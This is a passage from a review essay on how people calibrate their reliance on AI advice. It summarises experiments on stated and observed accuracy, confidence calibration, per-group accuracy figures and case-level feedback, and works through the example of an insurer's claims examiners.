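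In a second experiment, with 757 new workers, the model scored either 55% or 100% on the first 20 cases. The accuracy figure workers had read beforehand, 60% or 90%, still had an effect after a perfect score, but no detectable effect after a score of 55%. A third experiment, with 1,042 workers, set the first score at 55%, 80% or 100% and then showed everyone the same predictions on the last 20 cases. The better the model had scored, the more workers relied on it, whether they had read 50% or 90%. This time the figure they had read still had some effect even after a score of 55%, perhaps because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%.

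People therefore give a lot of weight to a score from 20 cases, which is a noisy measure. A model that is right 80% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-five chance of getting 14 or fewer right out of 20. In the third experiment, the model was right on 80% of the last 20 cases for everyone, so workers who had seen 55% and workers who had seen 100% were both adjusting to a score that didn't match its later accuracy. Yin and colleagues advise designers to show how uncertain such a score is.

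Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, added the model's confidence, its estimate of the chance that a particular prediction is right. They gave 1,224 online workers the same task with a model whose confidence was either always low (50–80%) or always high (80–100%). Workers read that the model's accuracy was 60% or 90%, and learned after 20 cases that it had scored 55% or 95%.

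High confidence made workers rate the predictions as more likely to be right, but had no reliable effect on how often they switched. Over the last 20 cases, on which all the models made the same predictions, the observed score had the largest effect on switching, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, compared with about a fifth for stated accuracy. Confidence had no effect that the researchers could detect. If they had measured only beliefs, they would have concluded that confidence mattered most. The researchers suggest that workers may have anchored on the confidence score because they gave their own estimates on the same 0-to-1 scale.

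This experiment compared a model whose confidence was generally high with one whose confidence was generally low. It does not show whether people can use confidence scores to pick out a single model's doubtful predictions, which they would need to do to improve their discrimination.

### Why some figures have no effect

Perhaps the figures of 60% and 70% had no effect because people find percentages hard to interpret. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 281 people recruited online. Participants decided on ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right on seven of them. One group saw only the advice. A second also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the figure with a comparison, such as that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast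 or the punctuality of French trains.

Neither the figure nor the comparisons detectably changed how often people followed the advice. Final accuracy was 54% with the advice alone, 55% with the figure and 48% with the figure and a comparison. He et al. suspect that the comparisons made people more aware that the system could be wrong, but this is only a guess. People who read a comparison did not follow the advice significantly less often, so it is unclear why their accuracy was lower.

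Misunderstanding percentages is probably not the main problem. People who were comfortable with numbers relied on the system no differently from people who were not. In a follow-up with 248 people, comparisons with familiar things worked no better than comparisons with unfamiliar ones.

Another possibility is that people ignore a figure that matches what they already expected. The best evidence comes from a lie detection experiment in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 545 Americans transcripts of a 1950s television game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. Participants picked a contestant in each of five transcripts, then saw the guesses of the language model GPT-4 and could switch to them. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one,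 two or three of the five, and told half of the participants how accurate it was.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change in participants' accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

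When the AI's accuracy was hidden, participants switched to its answer about equally often, whichever AI they had. Disclosing the accuracy reduced switching to the two worse AIs' answers and made no detectable difference for the best one. Participants who had seen no figure estimated afterwards that their AI had been right on about three of the five transcripts. Only the best AI had been right that often, so its 60% figure matched what participants already believed.

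The same explanation would fit the other experiments. If the speed-dating workers expected the model to be right 60% or 70% of the time, only figures of 90% and 95% would have surprised them, and the loan participants may have expected something close to 75%. Neither team asked people what accuracy they expected, so this is conjecture. Expectations also change with the technology. People now seem to start with high trust in language models, as Jones and colleagues found, so telling them a model's true accuracy may well lower their reliance on it.

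The accuracy figures disclosed in the lie-detection experiment were also better than any an employer could offer, because they described the same five transcripts that participants were judging. Yet people told that the AI had been right on only one of the five switched to its guess in 14% of cases. Picking one of three contestants at random is right 33% of the time, so a guess from an AI with 20% accuracy is a reason to choose a different contestant.

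The evidence that disclosure made people more accurate is weaker than the evidence that it changed their switching. With the worst AI, participants who didn't see the figure finished at 26% accuracy, and those who saw it finished at 25%. Accuracy fell five points in the group that didn't see the figure, but that group had started about six points higher than the other.

### What one figure leaves out

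An overall accuracy figure can help overseers decide how readily to accept the AI's outputs, but it doesn't show which outputs are wrong. If the examiner who is right on 70% of claims has only the two accuracy figures, the best option is to side with the 80% system in every dispute. This gives 80 correct decisions out of 100 but corrects none of the system's errors.

Treating the figure as a quota is also a mistake. An examiner who sides with the system in a random 80% of disputes, because it is right 80% of the time, makes only 78 correct decisions. For the same reason, an agreement rate equal to the AI's accuracy doesn't show that reliance is calibrated. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju point out that the speed-dating workers who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate agreed with it on only about 80% of cases, compared with about 75% for those who had read no figure. Workers who believed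 such a figure and had no other useful information should have agreed with the model on every case.

The loan experiment shows how many mistakes a general push towards acceptance can leave uncorrected. Participants' mistakes were split almost evenly between following wrong advice and rejecting right advice. As the advice was right on seven applications out of ten, these mistakes imply that participants accepted roughly 65% of the right advice and 79% of the wrong advice. The applications that misled the AI may have misled the participants too. Following the AI every time would have raised their accuracy from 52% to 70%, but they would then have accepted all of its errors.

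### When the figure describes different cases

The figure can also be wrong for the cases that overseers see. Developers usually measure accuracy on held-out data, meaning cases they did not use to train the model. In the first experiment by Yin and colleagues, the researchers built four models and truthfully stated their accuracy on 500 held-out cases as 60%, 70%, 90% and 95%. They then selected 40 cases on which all four models made the same predictions, 80% of them right. On those cases, the "95%" model was no more accurate than the "60%" model, and none of the stated figures was correct.

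The researchers created this mismatch on purpose, but an insurer could easily create one by accident. Suppose its system is right on 95% of windscreen claims and 60% of injury claims. If 80% of the test claims are for windscreens, overall accuracy is 88% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%). The insurer then starts paying simple windscreen claims automatically, so only 30% of the claims that reach examiners are for windscreens. On these claims the system is right about 70% of the time (0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60%). The system has not changed, but seeing 88% on the screen now encourages examiners to accept too many of its answers.

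The insurer can correct this by recalculating the figure from the claims that examiners review. If it has too few verified outcomes for that, it can at least describe the test data next to the figure, as Yin and colleagues suggest, so that examiners can see how their own claims differ.

### The overseer's own accuracy

To use the figure for the AI, overseers have to compare it with their own accuracy, which they may not know.

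A comparison of this kind may explain why every group in the first speed-dating experiment relied more on the model after the feedback screen. Only 68 of the 1,994 workers had scored at least as well as the model. Yin and colleagues considered three comparisons that workers might have made:

- **The model's score against its stated accuracy.** This would have lowered reliance among workers who had read 90% or 95% and then saw 80%, but their reliance did not fall.
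- **Their own score against the model's stated accuracy.** This would have lowered reliance among workers who had read 60%, scored 70% themselves and saw the model score 80%. Workers in this position switched 11 to 15 percentage points more often than before.
- **Their own score against the model's score.** This fits nearly all the results. The exception was workers who had read 90% and then saw the model score 55%. They did not rely on it more, even if their own score was lower still.

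The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. Every worker saw both scores, so the experiment cannot show how much of the increase came from workers learning their own score. It does suggest an easy step that Yin and colleagues recommend, which is to have people make some predictions by themselves before they use the model and show them how they did.

The insurer should calculate both scores from the same claims, using the judgments examiners made before seeing the system's mark. Judgments made afterward would partly reflect the system's help. The scores also depend on which cases are used. Rechkemmer and Yin's workers were right by themselves on 53.6% of the first 20 cases and 62.8% of the last 20. They had received no feedback on individual cases to learn from, so the second set was probably easier. A score from the first set would have understated their accuracy on the second.

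### Why feedback can make people abandon a good rule

Feedback does not always make people defer to a more accurate source. In a 1986 experiment by Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen, people used students' grades to judge which of them had won honours. They had a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. Those told the correct answer after each case departed from the rule more often than those who got no feedback.

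One likely reason is that feedback on each case draws attention to the rule's mistakes. Someone who sees the rule fail on three cases in ten may look for a pattern and try to predict the next failure. If the failures have no pattern that the person can detect, these attempts lower accuracy. Someone who follows a rule that is right 70% of the time on a random 70% of cases, and reverses it on the rest, is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

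The speed-dating workers saw only their own total and the AI's, with no individual failures, and nearly all of them scored lower than the AI. This might be why feedback increased their reliance, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. If it is, an insurer whose examiners cannot outperform the system might do better to show them the two totals than individual errors.

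### Overestimating one's own competence

Without a score, many people misjudge how well they are doing. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports an experiment in which 249 people recruited online answered logic questions with four possible answers. After answering each question, they saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After the first six, participants estimated how many they had got right.

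The 101 people who overestimated their score had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who estimated correctly. Their final accuracy was 45%, compared with 61% for the other group. The researchers conclude that people who overestimate their own ability rely too little on the AI as a result.

But the link comes partly from how the researchers measured it. Participants estimated their score after receiving the advice, and the researchers compared this estimate with the actual score. Participants who rejected correct advice scored lower, so they were more likely to count as overestimating their score, whatever they had thought of their ability beforehand. Overconfidence probably does make people reject advice, but the experiment cannot show how strong the effect is.

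Half of the participants then took a short tutorial. They answered four more questions and saw the correct answers, with an explanation of why their choice was wrong for each question they missed. Among the 87 people in this group who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14 on the next six questions. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among people who had overestimated themselves, which could be chance, and fell from 73% to 55% among people who had underestimated themselves.

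He, Kuiper and Gadiraju suggest that the tutorial gave the underestimators an illusion of superiority over the AI. Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation. People who do unusually well on six questions are more likely to underestimate their score, and people who do unusually badly are more likely to overestimate it. On the next six questions, both groups' scores will tend to move back towards the average, with or without a tutorial. Comparing all the participants who took the tutorial with all those who didn't take it avoids this problem, and that comparison showed no reliable effect on accuracy or reliance.

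### Knowing when to trust oneself

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, see a different weakness in the tutorial. The tutorial corrected people's estimate of their overall ability on the task, but an overseer has to decide case by case whether to accept the AI's output. They therefore tried to calibrate people's confidence in each answer, so that answers people were 70% sure of would be right about 70% of the time.

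To measure this, they use the expected calibration error. It sorts a person's answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Suppose our examiner feels 90% sure about half of the claims and is right about 90% of that half. On the other half, the examiner feels 70% sure but is right about only 50%. Overall accuracy is 70%, and the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

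A single accuracy figure for the AI can be much more useful when the examiner's confidence is well calibrated. If the system is right on 80% of the claims in each half, the examiner should keep their own answer on the claims they feel 90% sure about and defer on the rest. That gives 85% correct decisions, compared with 70% for the examiner alone and 80% for the system alone. The system's figure doesn't show which of its marks are wrong, but the examiner's confidence gives some indication by showing where the examiner is more likely than the system to be right.

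In a task where people predicted others' incomes, Ma and colleagues first confirmed that people whose confidence did not match their accuracy relied on the AI less appropriately. In a second study, without an AI, they compared three ways to improve the match: asking people to consider why the opposite answer might be right, asking them to treat their answers as bets, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Considering the opposite and receiving feedback both worked better than no intervention, but people found considering the opposite more complex and mentally demanding, and liked it less. Feedback therefore looks more practical for people who review cases all day.

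In a third study, which again included an AI, calibrating people's confidence reduced under-reliance and improved their decisions, but did not reduce over-reliance. This would be expected if most of the miscalibration was overconfidence, because people who become less sure of themselves defer to the AI more readily. They accept more of its correct advice but are no better at spotting wrong advice.

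The gain also depends on whether people are more confident in the cases they get right than in those they get wrong, which calibration alone does not guarantee. If the examiner felt 70% sure about every claim and was right on 70% of them, the expected calibration error would be zero, but the examiner could not tell which half of the claims to leave to the system.

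## Reporting accuracy separately for different kinds of cases

An insurer can show examiners where to defer to its system by reporting the system's accuracy separately for each kind of claim. The system in the earlier example is right on 95% of windscreen claims and 60% of injury claims. Suppose an examiner reviews 100 claims of each kind, is right on 70% of each when working alone, and makes errors unrelated to the system's.

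| Examiner's policy | Accepts right marks | Accepts wrong marks | Correct decisions out of 200 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgment on every claim | 70% | 30% | 140 | 1.05 |
| System's mark on every claim | 100% | 100% | 155 | 0 |
| System's mark on windscreens, own judgment on injuries | 88% | 38% | 165 | 1.51 |

An examiner who knows only that the system is right on 77.5% of claims overall should follow it every time. One who knows the separate figures should use the third policy, which gets ten more claims right. The examiner reads the files no better than before, but can now discriminate better between right and wrong marks by using the kind of claim, since 40 of the system's 45 errors are on injury claims.

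Separate accuracy figures don't help the examiner find errors within one kind of claim, so the examiner still misses all five windscreen errors. Their usefulness also depends on the examiner's own accuracy. An examiner who is right on only 55% of injury claims should follow the system on those too, so the separate figures would change none of their decisions.

Separate figures are also more likely to stay correct when the mix of claims changes. When the insurer started paying simple windscreen claims automatically, the overall figure became misleading, but the figures of 95% and 60% would still have been correct if the remaining windscreen claims were no harder than the earlier ones.

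### An algorithm that is equally good on easy and hard cases

Sometimes the AI is equally accurate on every kind of case and only the overseer's accuracy varies. Psychologists at the University of New South Wales studied this in three experiments published in 2022. In most of them, students watched a field of moving dots and judged whether it drifted left or right. An algorithm gave the correct direction 70% of the time on both easy and hard displays, and the researchers told the students so. Working alone, the typical student was correct on about 95% of easy displays and 52% of hard ones, so the best policy was to ignore the algorithm on easy displays and follow it on hard ones.

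The first experiment had two versions, one with 32 students judging dots and one with 55 students judging whether mammograms showed cancer. The students practised on easy images, learning the correct answer after each, and then worked without feedback. On some images, the algorithm's advice appeared without the students asking for it. On easy images, students were right about 90% of the time, and the advice made little difference. On hard images, it raised accuracy by 13 percentage points for mammograms and 4 for dots. Students still reached only 59% and 60%, although following the advice would have given them 70%.

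In the second experiment, 162 students could request the algorithm's answer by pressing a key and waiting one second. Half of the students practised only on easy displays, and the other half also practised on 80 hard ones. Separately, half of the students saw a summary after each later block of 80 displays. It showed their own accuracy on easy and on hard displays, the number of requests they had made, and their scores from earlier blocks.

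Practice on hard displays raised requests for help on hard displays from 30% to 40%, while requests on easy displays stayed at 8%. The extra practice did not make students better at seeing the motion, so its benefit probably came from showing them how badly they did without help. They had averaged 53% on the hard practice displays, and only one student had matched the algorithm.

The summaries had no overall effect on how often students asked for help. Among students who had practised only on easy displays, those who saw summaries asked for help on 15% of all displays, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Among students who had practised on both kinds, the figures were 27% with summaries and 21% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

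### Whether people used the summaries to track their own progress

The researchers had expected the summaries to make students compare themselves with the algorithm, but they suggest that students may have compared each score with their earlier ones to see whether they were improving. This would apply most to students who had never practised on hard displays and had no other measure of their performance on them. A student who hopes to improve has a reason to keep trying without help, and some students told the researchers that they wanted to compete with the algorithm.

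This is plausible because the summary listed the student's past scores but not the algorithm's. However, the researchers did not measure how students used the summaries, and they describe their explanation as speculative.

Another possible reason is that the summaries scored final answers, including those that students had taken from the algorithm. Students averaged 61% on hard displays in this part of the experiment, compared with 53% in practice, which brought their scores much closer to the algorithm's 70%. Each block contained only 40 hard displays, so a student with 61% accuracy would score 70% or more in about one block in six by chance. Scoring final answers would also explain why the summaries lowered requests only in the group that had practised on easy displays, since the students who had practised on hard displays had already seen a lower score from unaided work. Scoring only unaided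 judgments avoids this problem.

In the third experiment, with 65 students, every summary also showed the algorithm's score on easy and hard displays. All the students practised on both kinds. Half of them also read a hint that nobody in the previous experiment had scored above 65% on the hard displays, and that using the algorithm on those displays could give them 70%. This half's summaries also showed how much better or worse they would have done by following this strategy.

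Students with the hint requested help on 56% of hard displays and scored 65%, while those without it requested help on 47% and scored 63%. Both differences could be due to chance. Students with the hint scored above 65% on hard displays in more of the six blocks (4.2 compared with 3.3), but the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data.

Students asked for help more often than in the second experiment, but the algorithm's scores may not be the reason. Every student saw the scores, and the researchers had also changed the payments. To earn a bonus, students had to score above 65% on hard displays in only two of the six blocks, so they had little financial reason to keep asking for help after that. The experiment can't show how much students would have used the algorithm if every correct answer had counted toward their pay.

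Nearly all the students' success in using the algorithm selectively came from recognising which displays were hard. When they requested help on an easy display, they nearly always accepted right advice and often rejected wrong advice. On hard displays, they could not tell right advice from wrong. Every group followed the advice on these displays at least 83% of the time on average, with little difference between the two kinds.

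Seeing the algorithm fail on easy displays didn't make students less likely to use it on hard ones. Among 73 students who requested help on at least one easy display early in the second or third experiment, those who saw more errors later requested help on hard displays about as often as those who saw fewer. The researchers think students expected mistakes because they knew the algorithm was 70% accurate, but they didn't test this explanation with a comparison group that lacked the figure.

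### False alarms and misses

A designer can report the AI's two types of error separately instead of dividing cases by difficulty. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 70 people, mostly students, who looked for naval mines in sonar images. Half of the images contained a mine. A detection system drew a box around anything it classified as a mine.

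The system was right on 83% of images at both settings. At one setting, it drew a box on 12% of the images without a mine (a false alarm) and missed 22% of the mines. At the other, it raised false alarms on 24% of the images without a mine and missed 10% of the mines. All participants worked with both settings and received no feedback on their answers. Before each set of images, half of them learned the false-alarm rate and read that the setting also affected how many mines the system would detect.

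Participants who did not know the rates became more willing to report a mine when the system drew more boxes, although mines were no more common. Those who knew the rates kept their threshold almost constant and reported more trust in the system, but they were not detectably better at telling images with mines from images without them. Both groups were right on 81–82% of images with the system's help, no better than the 84% they managed without it after some practice.

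One reason may be that a false-alarm rate is hard to use. It describes images without a mine, and the participant doesn't know which images those are. What the participant can see is whether the system has drawn a box. The same results, rearranged by what appears on the screen, give more useful figures:

| Setting | System is right when it draws a box | System is right when it draws no box |
|---|---|---|
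| Fewer false alarms | 87% | 80% |
| More false alarms | 79% | 88% |

Given these figures, people should check images without a box more carefully at the first setting and those with a box at the second. Knocton and colleagues recommend testing the share of alarms that are right (the positive predictive value). The insurer would therefore report how often a "refuse" mark is right, rather than how many valid claims the system refuses.

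These figures, unlike the false-alarm rate, depend on how common the target is. If one image in 100 contained a mine, fewer than one in 25 boxes would be correct at the setting with more false alarms. The insurer would therefore have to calculate the figures from the mix of claims its examiners see.

### Different tasks for the same AI

People who use a single AI system for several tasks may need a separate accuracy figure for each, because they carry expectations over from one task to the next. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 240 American adults. Participants completed ten cases each of grammar checking, trip planning and answering questions about images, in random order. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar cases, 60% of the trips and 90% of the image questions.

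For each case, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right on the next case. Participants whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next task with an estimate about three points higher. Participants with higher estimates also let the AI answer more cases.

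This carry-over was misleading in the experiment because the AI's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on another. Some of it may be sensible, since someone who knows nothing about a system's travel planning might reasonably infer something about it from how well the system handles grammar. Participants also corrected their expectations slowly, changing their estimates after each case by only about half as much as they would have under the researchers' statistical model of ideal learning.

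Biswas and colleagues recommend showing the AI's reliability separately for each task. Their experiment supports their explanation of the problem but did not test this solution, since no participant saw reliability figures for each task. Showing the figure at the start of each task might correct people's first estimate of the AI's reliability, which matters most when they will handle only a few cases. Participants also decided whether to delegate before seeing any output, whereas an examiner who sees the system's mark may notice that something is wrong with it.

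### Describing a known weakness

Developers often know of particular cases that their system handles badly. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested the effect of describing such a weakness to people on the cases it affects. They gave each of 225 online workers one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and descriptions such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

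Each worker judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 95% of 20 ordinary cases, 40% of five cases from one group it was weak on, and 20% of five from another. In the bird task, for example, the two weak groups were a pair of similar wren species and a pair of similar woodpecker species. The researchers told everyone who saw the AI's answers that it was 90% accurate overall, although it was right on 73% of these 30 cases.

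The descriptions worked best on the woodpeckers. Workers could tell the two species apart when working alone, but did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answers, which were mostly wrong. Those who also saw the description did about as well as people working alone, because it warned them and so prompted them to use knowledge they already had.

On the satellite images, workers were right about 90% of the time without help and noticed the AI's errors without a warning, so the descriptions added little. On the hotel reviews, the descriptions made no detectable difference to accuracy in either group where the AI was weak. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that workers knew the AI was probably wrong but did not know whether to overrule it. But a review is either genuine or fake, so when the AI's answer is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Participants in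 the lie-detection experiment also failed to make full use of an accuracy figure that was worse than chance. A designer should probably state the action explicitly ("choose the opposite answer unless you have strong evidence for this one").

On the reviews and the birds, workers with descriptions were more accurate overall than people working alone. But they were not significantly more accurate overall on any of the three tasks than workers who saw only the AI's answers. With about 25 people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Cabrera and colleagues also report that descriptions of the weak groups made people rely more on the AI for ordinary cases. This would make sense, because someone who knows where the errors are concentrated has less reason to doubt the other answers. However, the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect on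 woodpeckers. Workers' trust ratings did not differ detectably.

Two later experiments support the idea that warnings help where the AI fails. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) had people supervise a changing process with an AI's support. Those who learned about a specific weakness of the AI performed better than those who did not, particularly when the AI made errors. The information did not lower their trust after they had used the system, so employers have little reason to hide a weakness for fear that people will stop using the AI.

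### Choosing the groups

Overseers must be able to tell which group a case belongs to before they decide on it. The Sydney students could see which displays were hard, and a claims examiner can see whether a claim concerns a windscreen. An accuracy figure for "fraudulent claims" would be useless, because finding out whether a claim is fraudulent is the examiner's job. "Complex claims" might work, but only if examiners agree on which claims are complex. The insurer can check this by asking several examiners to sort the same 50 claims.

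People are not always good at finding the groups themselves. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which participants studied cases and wrote their own descriptions of where an AI was weak or strong. Only half of them described the groups accurately, and those who did performed better afterwards. Software can also label each case, as Cabrera and colleagues did by showing the description on the screen. This suits groups that a computer can identify more easily than a person can, such as reviews with fewer than 50 words.

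Accuracy must also differ between the groups in a way that changes what the overseer should do. *Effective Human-AI Teams* gives a method for finding such groups automatically. It needs past cases with correct answers, people's unaided judgments and a record of when they relied on the AI. The software looks for clusters of similar cases in which most share the same best action, either using the AI's answer or ignoring it. Each cluster must be large enough and must offer a minimum gain, which for simple right-or-wrong decisions is

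gain = errors people make on the group now − errors they would make by following the rule for it.

Suppose examiners currently follow the system on every claim. On 100 injury claims they make 40 errors, and using their own judgment would reduce this to 30. On windscreen claims, following the system is already the better choice, so a rule about them would prevent no errors. Splitting windscreen claims into front and rear windows would give examiners more to read without changing any decision, unless the system's accuracy on one of the two fell below their own.

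The overseer's accuracy should be broken down by kind of case along with the AI's, because a large drop in the AI's accuracy may not matter if the overseer finds the same cases just as hard. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) makes the related argument that guidance on when to rely on an AI should help most when people and the AI are good at different kinds of cases.

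Mozannar and colleagues used a language model to describe each cluster and then taught people the resulting rules before they started work. When people looked for traffic lights in noisy images, the training improved accuracy by 5.2% compared with no training. On multiple-choice questions, the training had no effect, and people performed worse when they were shown recommendations about when to use the AI without being trained first. People therefore don't always benefit from being told about groups in which the best action differs.

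Cabrera and colleagues recommend descriptions that are short, suggest an action, and cover only weaknesses that are common or have serious consequences. People start to ignore warnings they see all the time, and long lists are hard to remember. Each additional split also means that each figure is based on fewer checked cases, which makes it less reliable. For the insurer, a good start would be to report one figure for injury claims and one for all other claims, adding another group only when it would change what examiners do.

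## Telling overseers after each case whether the AI was right

Case-level feedback gives the examiner the correct answer after each decision. It contains more information than any accuracy figure, which summarises many cases and never shows a particular mistake. An examiner who kept a careful record could work out the system's overall accuracy, their own, and how accurate each was on any kind of claim. They might also spot a pattern in the system's errors that the insurer had missed.

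Without a record, what examiners learn depends on which claims they remember. If an examiner is right on 70 of 100 claims and the system on 80, case-level feedback might show 24 claims that only the system got right and 14 that only the examiner got right. An examiner who remembers the 14 twice as well as the 24 may conclude that they judge claims better than the system does. Seeing both totals would prevent that mistake.

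### Choosing between one's own answers and the aid's

Mary Dzindolet, Hall Beck and their colleagues ran a series of experiments on feedback and reliance around 2000. They describe the basic procedure in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001). Students saw about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, each for three-quarters of a second. About half showed a soldier in camouflage. Students said whether they had seen a soldier and how confident they were, and only then saw an automated aid's answer.

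After the last photograph, some students learned how many errors they and the aid had made. All the students then chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly chosen trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar experiment from 1999, 67% of students ignored the aid even though it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

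Choosing their own answers over the aid's cost the students little. A student who was wrong on 20% of the photographs, with an aid that was wrong on 10%, could expect to earn $4.00 from their own answers and $4.50 from the aid's. Students also had to choose one source for all ten trials, whereas an examiner can follow the system on some claims and overrule it on others. The experiments therefore show that students strongly preferred their own answers, but not how well they would have judged when to follow the aid.

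*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments with nearly 275 students, who tended to rely on themselves. They rated automated aids more favourably than human ones, yet were more likely to under-rely on the automated ones.

Many students may have kept their own answers after seeing the error totals because they understood the totals but still preferred to rely on themselves. In *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) distinguish appraisal errors, in which people misjudge which source is better, from intent errors, in which they know which is better but disregard it. The researchers told participants how many errors they and a machine had made. Some participants then chose between their own answers and the machine's, while others chose between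 another person's answers and the machine's. The first group under-relied on the machine more and over-relied on it less than the second. The researchers call this unwillingness to use a machine the John Henry effect, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. Feedback can correct examiners' estimates of the system, but those who want to beat it may still under-rely on it.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three further studies that point to a different obstacle. Students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors, those who didn't know why it might err distrusted even reliable aids.

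Case-level feedback could have the same effect, because it draws attention to the system's errors. In the experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people who learned the correct answer after each case abandoned a good rule more often. An insurer could try to avoid this by updating the examiner's and the system's scores after every claim without revealing which claims the system got wrong. But the examiner would lose the chance to learn from those errors, so this approach makes sense only where examiners are unlikely to learn to catch them.

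### How one error can outweigh a good record

How much one error should matter depends on how accurate the overseer thinks the AI might be. Suppose an examiner believes that a new system is either good, with 90% accuracy, or poor, with 60% accuracy. A poor system is four times as likely to get a given claim wrong (40% compared with 10%), so an error multiplies the odds that the system is poor by four. A good system is 1.5 times as likely to get a claim right, so each correct answer multiplies the odds that the system is good by 1.5. Four correct answers therefore outweigh one error, since 1.5⁴ is about 5.

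If the examiner expects a working machine to make no errors, however, they will take a single error as proof that the machine is faulty, and no number of correct marks will change their mind. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues call this expectation a "perfect automation" schema. They use it to explain why students under-relied more on automated aids than on human ones, since nobody expects a person to be perfect.

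Errors on easy cases may be especially damaging. A student who sees a soldier and then reads that the aid found none doesn't need feedback to know that the aid is wrong. The student might also assume that an aid that fails on an easy photograph must be useless on hard ones. That would be a reasonable guess about another person, but the photographs that are hard for software can differ from those that are hard for people. Without feedback, the student also can't tell that the aid was right when it detected a soldier they had missed. Feedback after each case can correct this imbalance by revealing those successes, but it also confirms every error.

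Later research found the same reaction to errors in other kinds of task. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people avoided an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to errors by an AI tool that draws diagrams. In the study, 577 American adults watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and saw whether each succeeded. The tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. After seeing a summary of the results, participants bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

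| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool kept succeeding at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More errors led to lower bids, as expected. But the last column, calculated from the success rates, suggests that participants undervalued the best tool most. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and some may have doubted their ability to do so.

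Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by only one or two cents more than failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Failures on simple diagrams did lower participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them. Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which errors on easy tasks also lowered people's estimates of a system's accuracy. Obvious errors may therefore affect what people say about an AI more than whether they use it.

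People sometimes keep using automation after it fails. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues describe experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. One part of the plant failed periodically, but people rarely switched between automatic and manual control, even after a failure. The students who judged moving dots also kept using their algorithm after seeing it fail, perhaps because they knew from the start that it made mistakes.

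This suggests that an insurer should tell examiners, before they see any errors, how many to expect. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment on alarms that supports this. People tend to ignore an alarm after several false ones, but publicising the alarm's reliability reduced this tendency.

### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues found that telling students why the aid might make mistakes also reduced the damage from visible errors. An aid that searches for human shapes, for example, might mistake a shadow for a soldier. Students who knew why the aid might err both trusted and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

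The explanation probably works by correcting the belief that a working machine never fails. Once students know that shadows can cause a working aid to make mistakes, an error is no longer proof that the aid is faulty. But the same explanation is true of an aid that is wrong on 10% of photographs and one that is wrong on 40%. Students learn why errors happen but not how many to expect, so the explanation can raise reliance on bad aids as well as good ones.

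The descriptions that Cabrera and colleagues tested were more useful because they identified the cases where the AI was weak and gave its accuracy on them. An examiner who reads that "the system sometimes misreads handwritten dates" may only become more forgiving of it, but one who reads that "the system is right on 55% of claims with handwritten dates" knows which claims to check and how carefully.

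### Feedback on a good alarm and a poor one

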